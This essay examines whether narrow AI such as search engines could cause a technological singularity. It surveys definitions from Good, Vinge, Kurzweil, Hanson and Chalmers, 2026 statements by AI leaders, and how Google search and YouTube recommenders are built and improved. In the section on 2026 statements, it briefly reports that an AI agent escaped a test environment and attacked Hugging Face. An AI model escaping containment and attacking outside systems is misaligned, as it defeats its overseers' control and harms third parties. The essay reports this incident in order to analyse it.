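# Could narrow AI such as search engines bring about a technological singularity without strong AI?

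## What do "singularity", "strong AI" and "narrow AI" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that human affairs can no longer continue, or be predicted, as before. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) traces the term back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress and a coming "singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term in 1983 and made it more widely known with a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a popular audience in 2005. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause the singularity, usually in the form of a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, which they call general or strong AI.

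Search engines have used AI techniques for decades, billions of people rely on them, and they do their job far better than any human could. But a system that ranks web pages cannot drive a car or draft a will. It is narrow AI, meaning AI made for one kind of task. Whether web search is an early part of a singularity or something different altogether depends on terms that people use loosely, and on an argument from 1965 that is still the starting point for most of the discussion.

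### Good's argument

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The steps of his reasoning are below. Good left step 4 implicit, and Chalmers filled it in.

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
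2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then a better designer than people can design something better still. The machine can therefore design a machine that surpasses it.
5. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and so on.

Good called the resulting series of increasingly capable machines an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, and he expected that machine before 2000. A section of the same paper covers recall and information retrieval, the field that includes search engines, but in his account the explosion starts with the ultraintelligent machine.

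Good assumes generality from the start with the word "all". His machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including engineering, so he doesn't have to show separately that it would be a capable engineer. Step 3 would fail if the machine were the world's best chess program, because surpassing people at chess doesn't imply being able to design chess programs.

After step 3, though, the argument uses only one item on the long list of activities, designing machines. A machine that beat every engineer at this but could not write a limerick would set off the same run of successors. In 1959, Good had required only a machine good enough that people could set it to designing a better one. Good (1962) described a longer route, in which the machine becomes a general learner before it becomes an engineer. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale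 it up to that of a human baby, educate it, teach it how it is built, and then ask it for a larger and more economical design.

Chalmers makes the loophole explicit by replacing "intelligence" with any capacity, G, such that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. People must also be able to build a system with more G than they have themselves. If both conditions hold, and nothing such as a disaster or a deliberate halt intervenes, G grows from one generation to the next, along with any other capacity that reliably increases with it. For example, G might be programming ability, and some specific kind of reasoning might increase with it. Chalmers says the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, so long as it could improve itself or design improved successors. But the clearest case he knows of is humans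 building machines more intelligent than themselves, and he does not find it obvious that anything less intelligent could do the equivalent.

Ranking web pages does not look like a G. A search engine produces an ordered list of pages, and even a very good list is not a design for a better search engine. If there is a loop here, it runs through the engineers who read the pages. Programming is a much better candidate, but it is less clear that a program that could design its own successors would still be narrow. Designing an AI system involves doing mathematics, writing code, deciding which experiment to run and working out why the last one failed. A machine that did all of that well would already have much of the breadth that narrow AI lacks by definition.

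An intelligence explosion also depends on how much better each machine is than the one before. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his sketch of how it could fail, a 10% gain yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such improvements would add up to a total gain of about 21%, too little for an explosion. The philosopher Thorstad attacks the argument on these grounds in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, holding that its growth assumptions lack support. The difficulty applies to narrow and general machines alike, because producing a successor is not enough if the successors improve by less and less.

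### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

In a 2005 *Forbes* essay, Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" (quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence*, 2005). His examples include programs that route e-mail, diagnose heart disease and land aircraft, and he thought modern civilisation would stop functioning if all such software failed. By this definition, a system that ranks web pages is narrow AI because people built and trained it for that task and a few closely related ones.

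General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most cognitive tasks at about human level or better. For example, such a system could keep a firm's accounts this month and learn to handle its contracts the next. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes "technical AI", which automates particular tasks very well but has only limited ability to learn or reason, from work that aims at a generally intelligent agent. The distinction has become harder to make since then. Large language models translate, write programs and answer questions about law, so they are not narrow in the way that a ranking system is, and people disagree about whether the strongest of them already count as general AI.

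Superintelligence is a much higher standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Pathmind paraphrases, defines it as an intellect that substantially exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. A machine would qualify if it outdid the leading physicists at physics, the leading lawyers at law, and the best people in nearly every other field. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

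Narrow AI is limited in breadth, not necessarily in performance, so the three terms do not form a single scale. Pathmind describes a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, that rates a system separately on how broad its abilities are and how well it performs. A search engine scores very high on performance and low on breadth. Kurzweil remarked in the same essay that a couple of minutes with Google was enough to demonstrate the superiority of machines at searching vast databases. He was right, but superhuman performance at one task has been common since the pocket calculator, and it does not make Google's search engine a superintelligence or even a step below one.

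### The two senses of "strong AI"

Kurzweil contrasted narrow AI with "strong" AI, a term that already had another meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) had introduced it for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He used "weak" AI for the modest view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, which he did not dispute.

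Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one, a man gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. Any reader can infer that he did not eat it, although this is not in the story, and Schank's program could draw the same kind of inference. To test whether such a program understands the story, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. In his view, a computer that runs the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. Some critics replied that the whole system, meaning the man together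 with his rulebook and scratch paper, might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

Kurzweil, unlike Searle, defines strong AI by what a machine can do. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) gives his definition as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence", along with his estimate that 10 quadrillion calculations a second would provide the functional equivalent of all the regions of the brain. If Searle is right, a machine could fully meet Kurzweil's standard without understanding a single word.

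Good's argument requires ability but not understanding. Suppose the sheets of paper coming out of Searle's room carry designs for a better computer. A factory could build it, and it would run just as well whether or not anyone in the room understood the symbols. If that computer then produced a better design in the same way, a series of increasingly capable machines would have begun. Chalmers handles the objection by stipulating that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Searle's thought experiment gives no reason to doubt that such outputs are possible, since it grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

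Step 1 of the argument, however, explicitly stipulates breadth and level of ability. Without them, step 3 needs other support, such as direct evidence that a particular machine is good at designing machines.

If Good's argument works at all, it works without strong AI in Searle's sense, so a person can accept the Chinese room argument and still expect a singularity. The dispute over search engines concerns Kurzweil's sense, in which strong AI means general AI. Many people also say "weak AI" when they mean narrow AI, which adds to the confusion. A machine that could run every laboratory on Earth would not be narrow, even if it fell short of strong AI by Searle's standard.

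### Three separate questions

Asking whether narrow AI could bring about a singularity without strong AI runs together three questions:

- Does the definition of a singularity require strong AI?
- Could narrow AI bring about a singularity on its own? (The sufficiency claim says that it could.)
- Does narrow AI help to bring about a singularity that something else completes? (The contribution claim says that it does.)

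Writers use "singularity" in different senses. Chalmers describes a loose sense, in which ever-faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, and a core sense, in which a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge tied the word to greater-than-human intelligence, while Kurzweil put more weight on the pace of change. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description fits the loose sense better than it fits an explosion that begins when a particular kind of machine arrives.

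A person can give different answers to the three questions without contradicting themselves. Someone may count runaway change from any cause as a singularity, so that the definition does not require strong AI, and still think that nothing like a search engine could cause one. Someone else may define a singularity as involving superintelligence and yet accept the sufficiency claim, because a narrow program for designing AI systems might produce the superintelligence. A person who rejects sufficiency may still accept contribution, because they think that search engines saved researchers time on the way to general AI and that general AI would then cause the singularity.

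In the sufficiency claim, "on its own" most sensibly means "without general AI". For the claim to be true, narrow systems, together with the people who build and use them, would have to keep the acceleration going. If the phrase also excluded people, the claim would be false from the start, because every search engine needs people to write the pages, type the queries and maintain the software.

The contribution claim has the opposite problem of being almost too easy to defend. Electricity and printed textbooks also helped AI researchers, but it would be odd to say that either began a singularity. The claim is worth arguing about only if narrow AI has made a singularity more likely, or brought it closer, by an amount that someone could at least try to estimate.

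## Does a singularity have to involve superhuman intelligence?

The answer depends on which definition of a singularity one uses. Suppose the world economy, which now takes about 15 years to double, starts doubling every month. New drugs, materials and machines arrive faster than anyone can learn about them, let alone regulate them. Thousands of narrow AI programs drive the boom. One lays out computer chips, another predicts which molecules will bind to which proteins, and another finds the right paper among a hundred million. None can do another's job, so people choose the goals and carry results from one program to the next. Whether such a boom could happen is a separate question, but it would be a singularity under some definitions and not others.

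### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's reply

A singularity in von Neumann's sense probably doesn't have to involve superhuman intelligence. *John von Neumann*, Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, summarizes a conversation between them in one sentence. The ever-accelerating progress they discussed seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's, so it is only weak evidence of von Neumann's view. Still, the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines and gives technology in general as the only cause. A remark about thinking machines would have been natural, since the obituary also describes von Neumann's late work on computing machines, automata and the nervous system.

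Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam's sentence and commented that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That describes the imagined narrow AI boom fairly well, so Vinge would not count it as a singularity.

Vinge drew the line there because he expected greater-than-human intelligence to outpace humans about as much as humans outpace animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can model the world in their heads and try things out, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Speed alone would not produce this whole gap. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a very fast dog would gain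 any human insight from a thousand years of life. Similarly, a chip-layout program running a million times faster would still only lay out chips.

Vinge also expected that, without a singularity, hardware would improve until the early 2000s and then level off, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements required. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and later generations would probably remember a golden age that was also the end of progress. So he thought a boom without superhuman intelligence would stop, but the cause he described was the failure to automate design, which is different from the lack of a superhuman mind. If narrow programs could do the design work, his reason for expecting a plateau would disappear, and only his definition would keep the boom from counting as a singularity. Even that definition might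 allow it, because Vinge thought a computer network and its users might together amount to a superhuman entity.

### Kurzweil's threshold

Kurzweil probably would not accept the boom as a singularity, even though he puts so much weight on the pace of change. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that by the early 2030s the world would be adding enough computing power each year to match all living human brains, whose combined capacity he put at roughly 10²⁶ calculations per second. He said that this would still not be the singularity, because it would not yet bring a profound expansion of human intelligence.

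Kurzweil chose 2045 instead because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent about $1 trillion a year at that price, it would buy 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, describes Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI exceeds humanity's collective intelligence, but Kurzweil's own threshold is far higher. Kahn also notes that Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain implants.

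Kurzweil does not use the word "singularity" even for hardware that rivals every brain on Earth, so he would probably not use it for an economy full of excellent single-purpose software. He sees acceleration as the evidence that a singularity is coming, and the singularity itself as a level of intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky found it annoying that people mixed such ideas together. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one:

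- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil). Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up. In the strong version it follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.
- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. In the strong version nobody can predict that future at all, since knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart.
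- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good and Yudkowsky himself). Minds smarter than any human will use their intelligence to make still smarter ones. In the strong version each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will continue at the same pace even after much faster minds are driving it.

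Only Accelerating Change leaves room for narrow AI, because its core claim doesn't involve minds. But the claim also has no threshold. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that change is faster today than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. That may well be true, but it doesn't identify any date as the singularity. Kurzweil identifies one by adding a level of intelligence to the claim, which leaves no room for narrow AI.

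Yudkowsky explains the Event Horizon school's strong claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But Deep Blue could only play chess. If its moves are a good example of unpredictability, then a machine only has to beat people in one field to be unpredictable there, and thousands of narrow programs could make a whole economy hard to predict.

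Yudkowsky also complained about definitions given without a supporting argument. The Extropians, a group of futurists, had once defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition. The same question applies to any definition of a singularity based on growth alone.

### Hanson's growth rates

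The economist Robin Hanson argues that sudden jumps in growth have happened before and seem to follow a pattern. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure" from earlier trends. He counted perhaps five eras in which something doubled in size at fixed intervals: the universe, brains, the hunting economy, the farming economy and the industrial economy. According to a passage reproduced in the blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), each era eventually gave way to one that grew 60 to 250 times as fast.

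The industrial economy doubles in about 15 years. Working backwards with Hanson's multipliers, the farming economy would have needed between 900 and 3,750 years to double, and the hunting economy tens or hundreds of thousands. Working forwards, in a passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, Hanson expected that another such jump would make the economy double in somewhere from a week to a month. (This is a little faster than his multipliers imply. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months.)

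The imagined boom is a 180-fold speed-up, which falls within his range, so it counts as a singularity whatever caused it. The rise of farming and the industrial revolution also qualify, and nobody thinks a superhuman mind caused either of them.

Hanson does expect machines to be the main driver of the next speed-up. He wrote that a revolutionary speed-up needs a remarkable enabling tool, and that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely". Human-level AI is therefore a promising candidate for the cause of a singularity, but not part of its definition. His older 1998 paper, summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, separates the singularity from AI even more clearly. He argued that the economy has a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits returns on investment, and a fast mode, in which the world's wealth limits investment.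 Historical trends suggested to him that the economy might enter the fast mode in about a century and a half, and he asked whether some new technology could bring the change sooner.

The pattern is weak as a forecast because only two of the transitions, to farming and to industry, took place between human economies. Hanson said on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine's opening was a bit too bold. His draft had said that the coming economy "might" amaze people and "may" follow a discontinuity, whereas in the printed version he expects one. Still, the pattern provides the clearest definition of a singularity discussed here, because anyone with economic statistics can check whether it has been met.

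### Chalmers and the question of consciousness

Chalmers takes the core meaning of "singularity" to be Good's intelligence explosion. He turned the idea into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
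3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and each premise assumes that no disaster or deliberate halt prevents the development. Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise requires a method of making intelligence that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm is probably such a method, but biological reproduction is not, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning.

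The all-narrow boom contains no AI in this sense, so it fails at the first premise. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", with each generation of systems creating the next. His definition doesn't require economic growth. If a laboratory reached superintelligence in a year and then locked the machine away, this would count as a singularity even if the economy never changed. The scenario has some plausibility. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) makes a milder version of the point, that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

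Chalmers also discusses a "speed explosion", which is logically independent of growing intelligence. Suppose human-level AI designs new processors, runs on them, and needs two years of its own working time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Physics would stop the process well short of infinite speed, but until then the machines only have to get faster, not smarter. Chalmers assumes human-level designers, but the arithmetic holds for any designers that run on the chips they design. A narrow program would therefore do if it could handle the whole design cycle without people, though that is a big assumption.

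None of these versions requires a conscious machine. Kahn notes that both Vinge and Kurzweil expected AI to become self-aware, and Vinge's talk of machines "waking up" can make self-awareness seem like part of the definition. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and leaves consciousness out of his premises. He believes that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important features of a mind. Consciousness would block his argument only if it were nonphysical, affected behaviour, and could not be emulated or created artificially. He sees little evidence for that, although he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

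### What AI leaders meant in 2026

In 2026, several prominent people announced that the singularity had begun or was close, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Most of them help run companies that sell AI, which is a reason to examine their definitions as well as their confidence.

In January, Elon Musk posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports. In a later post, quoted by Axios, he gave a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Like Good, Musk uses ability as the test, but he writes "many" where Good wrote "all". Taken literally, his reason would allow narrow AI to count, because enough programs that are each superhuman at one task are together superhuman at many things. He presumably had the latest general models in mind, though.

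Sam Altman's version of the singularity is about pace. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes his July remark, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and contrasts his gradual version with the unmistakable break that Kurzweil expected. In a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that each new ability would soon become routine. This view is close to Yudkowsky's Accelerating Change and has the same weakness. If every new ability can count as a sign that the singularity has arrived, it is hard to say what evidence would show that it hasn't.

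Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman for a different reason. A few days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI was one part of a singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said this agent was still trying to complete a task people had given it. His criterion is independence, rather than speed or intelligence, and the imagined boom would not meet it at all.

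Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. According to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, he said that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The remark doesn't include a definition of the singularity, but the word "foothills" suggests that it has not yet arrived.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest account. In May, he asked in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity". In October, he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that "the singularity is here", and he printed the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He first defines the singularity by its effect, as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up. He then quotes Vinge on what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress,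 which defines the singularity by its cause.

Clark's evidence fits the second definition better than the first. It includes AI systems that propose solutions to famous mathematical problems, design viruses from scratch and operate laboratory equipment, and Anthropic researchers who produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He thinks the most important fact is that the same underlying technology, and mostly the same model, is behind these examples. Because this argument relies on the technology being general, it doesn't support the idea of a singularity made of narrow machines. He expects the general speed-up of science to happen in the coming years.

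Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, looked only at effects. They told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, though they admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to company figures reported by Kahn, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new business was making 50% more revenue than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. But these figures cover one company, and even if the entire world economy grew by 50% a year, it would take about 20 months to double, compared with Hanson's week to a month.

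The announcements were also premature by the standard of Good and Chalmers. In August, Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, so AI was not yet building its own successors with minimal human guidance.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

Some writers define the singularity by the process that drives it. Tan (2020), in *Singularity may not require AGI*, calls it the point at which AI can improve itself faster than humans can. This definition doesn't depend on how broad the AI's abilities are, so general AI may be unnecessary, as the title suggests. The table applies the main definitions to the boom in which all the AI is narrow.

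| Definition | What makes it a singularity | Does the all-narrow boom count? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Progress so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before | Yes |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence drives progress | No, unless people and machines together count as superhuman |
| Kurzweil | A profound expansion of human intelligence | No |
| Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | A sudden, very large jump away from past growth | Yes |
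| Chalmers | Successive machines reach superintelligence | No |
| Tan | AI improves itself faster than humans can | Only if the programs improve themselves |

Kurzweil's and Chalmers's definitions require a certain level of intelligence, so they rule out a singularity from narrow AI alone, whatever search engines can do. Narrow AI could still help build the superhuman intelligence, but it could not replace it. Vinge's definition also requires superhuman intelligence, but it allows people and their machines to reach that level together. Von Neumann's and Hanson's definitions leave the question open to evidence.

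The definition matters because people draw conclusions from the word "singularity". Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In a boom driven by narrow AI, the programs would still be tools. The pace might overwhelm people, but no program would outthink them in every area, so a warning about superintelligence wouldn't automatically apply. Chalmers says that people care about a singularity because they care about explosions in particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about world peace. Narrow AI could transform science and weapons without helping to bring about world peace.

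We can test whether this dispute is only verbal by dropping the word "singularity" and asking whether an economy with only narrow machines could keep doubling every month. Someone who says yes but declines to call that a singularity disagrees only about the word. But Vinge's 1993 scenario suggests the answer is no, because he expected progress to level off if people could not automate design. Hanson's account leaves the possibility open, because any sufficiently remarkable tool might be enough. This is a real disagreement about how growth works, and the answer depends on how much of the work of invention narrow machines can take over.

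## How do search engines and recommender systems work, and how narrow are they?

A search engine turns a few typed words into an ordered list of web pages. A recommender system makes a similar list using what a person has watched, clicked or bought instead. Both have improved for decades. Whether narrow AI could keep an acceleration going without general AI depends heavily on who or what makes the improvements. Much of the public detail about Google's search engine comes from an antitrust case the US government brought against the company in 2020, in which its engineers explained how the engine works.

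### From crawling to ranking

Nobody keeps a central register of web pages, so a search engine has to find them. According to Google's guide for website owners, the first stage is crawling, in which a program downloads the pages on a list, extracts their links and adds any new addresses to the list. The program also runs each page's code in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites load their text only when the code runs.

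The next stage is indexing. Software analyses the text, titles and images on each page, groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative page from each group. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its opinion on remedies in the antitrust case, cites an exhibit in which removing duplicates cuts 1 trillion extracted links to the 100 billion that Google processes for possible indexing. Like the index at the back of a book, the search index lists the pages that contain each word, so a search for "bicycle repair" can start from two lists instead of the whole web.

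When someone types a query, the engine interprets it and retrieves candidate pages. Google engineer Pandu Nayak demonstrated this on a call with the company's lawyers, according to notes in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). He typed "james allan umass", and the software expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", recognised "James" as a first name and allowed for the spelling "Allen".

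Google can also retrieve pages with RankEmbed, a model that turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two lists by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. RankEmbed could find a page on mending punctures for someone who typed "flat tyre", even if the page contained neither word. Nayak said that it was extremely fast and worked well on common queries but could do poorly on rare ones.

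Ranking then puts the candidates in order. Google computes more than 100 raw signals, which are numbers that describe a page or how well it fits the query, and combines them into a total score. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) lists the three fundamental ones:

- **Anchors:** links from other pages.
- **Body:** the words on the page itself.
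- **Clicks:** how long searchers stayed on the page before going back to the results.

These are the main factors in a page's relevance to the query. A separate quality score measures how trustworthy the page is and stays mostly the same across queries.

### PageRank

One input to the quality score is PageRank, which goes back to Google's beginnings. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google as a prototype with at least 24 million pages that made heavy use of the links between them. PageRank treats a link as a vote, and the vote counts for more if the page that casts it has a high score itself. In a common form, the score of a page *p* is

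$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. In *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, Boldi, Vigna and Santini explain *d* by imagining a web surfer who, at each step, clicks on a random link with probability *d* and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

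Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The first term of the formula is then 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05, and the scores must satisfy three equations:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

A's vote splits in half because A has two links. A computer can start each page at a third of the total and apply the equations repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

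| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Final | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

C scores slightly higher than A because it gets half of A's vote and all of B's. A has only one incoming link but scores almost as high, because that link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page.

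The formula involves no learning. The scores change when the links change, but the method stays the same however many people search. Google still uses PageRank, although Kim described the current version as a measure of a page's distance from a known good source. Using that distance presumably makes it harder to raise a page's ranking by creating thousands of worthless pages that link to it.

### How ranking came to be learned

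Google's traditional ranking resembled Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words in the query and gives rare words more weight. Over time, the company tuned more and more of the ranking using human ratings and clicks.

The ratings come from people Google pays to judge search results. Trial slides from the US Department of Justice (2023) list parts of the engine that Google tuned to match these judgements, including two machine-learning models, RankBrain and DeepRank. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, did not train on the ratings, but they were also used to compare the two engines. The slides give this as a reason why Google's true lead over Bing was smaller than the measured one.

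The click data go into Navboost, which counts how often people clicked on each page after each query over the most recent 13 months. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, said that it "is not a machine-learning system. It's just a big table", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* reports. This is compatible with the trial slides, because the table only stores counts, while the functions that turn those counts into scores have parameters that Google learned by maximising the human ratings.

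Kim said that almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank was hand-crafted. For most of them, engineers use regression to fit a curve to page content, clicks and rater labels. They can then inspect and adjust the curve, so they know what to fix when something breaks. He thought Microsoft's more complex machine learning made Bing harder to repair. But he and Nayak gave their accounts on calls with Google's lawyers. The company was then arguing that rivals could copy its work if the court made it share data, so both men had a reason to emphasise how much of the ranking was careful engineering.

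Learning from clicks is also risky. People often click on the first result just because it is first. Nayak described an early signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked on it. Unmodified, this signal would have reinforced the engine's existing order, so an engineer adjusted it for position. According to Nayak, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether a result helped anyone.

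### Recommender systems

A recommender may have millions of items to choose from and no query to narrow them down, so it usually works in two stages. A fast, rough model picks perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as videos that people with similar histories have watched. A slower, more accurate model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, and the system uses the predictions to rank them.

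The order depends heavily on what the engineers choose to have the second model predict. Suppose one video has a 60% chance of getting a click, and people who click on it watch for three minutes on average. Another has a 30% chance, but its viewers stay for ten minutes. A system that ranks by clicks puts the first video on top. A system that ranks by expected viewing time puts the second on top, because it averages 3 minutes of viewing each time it is shown, compared with 1.8 for the first.

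YouTube's ranking model looks beyond the next click. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, explain that it estimates the long-term value of a whole ordering of videos. They would like to maximise long-term satisfaction, but the evidence for it is sparse and can take days or weeks to arrive. The model therefore trains on a proxy reward, a stand-in that engineers build from signals such as watch time, survey answers and whether people come back. The paper writes the problem as one optimisation inside another, which in simplified form is

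$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta, \Phi) \qquad\qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi))$$

In the left-hand expression, θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and *L* is the model's error on the proxy. Φ is the design, including the model's structure, the training method and the reward itself. Training automatically finds the best weights for a given design. The right-hand expression represents the search for the design that does best on *M*, the results that the company measures on live users. Human researchers have traditionally done this search.

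### Who improves the system?

Search engines and recommender systems improve through retraining and redesign. In retraining, the system logs how people use it, and a training program adjusts the weights to fit the logs. The new weights change what people see, which produces new logs. This loop can run without an engineer intervening.

Redesigning a system is slower than retraining it. Engineers look for failures, decide what the model should predict and change its code. They then usually run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. If the results are good enough, they launch the change, and retraining continues with the new design.

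Retraining alone only makes a system better at a fixed task using a fixed method. The trouble with content farms illustrates this limit. In about 2008, some websites were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. One of Google's signals measured quality partly by how many other pages linked to a page, and the farms were built to exploit the rankings. Retraining a ranking model on fresh data would not have revealed that it needed a different measure of quality. People noticed the problem, set up a team and developed new signals. They also had to intervene after reports that a Holocaust denier's page ranked first for the query "did the Holocaust occur".

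A ranking model cannot do that work because it only produces scores. It cannot give itself a new goal, replace its own method or plan an experiment. More data won't necessarily help much either. Nayak said that Google was using less and less data for its machine learning models, going from 90 days of data to 60, for example, even though its rule was to use more whenever that would improve the product. This suggests that the extra logs had stopped adding much.

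At YouTube, though, engineers no longer do all the redesign themselves. Wang and colleagues at Google built two agents that run on its Gemini language models. One proposes changes to the recommender's code, trains the new versions and scores them on past data. The other chooses the most promising versions and tests them on live traffic. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when people do the work. They cut the model's training time to an eighth and found a better reward setting in two weeks, after several months of manual attempts had failed.

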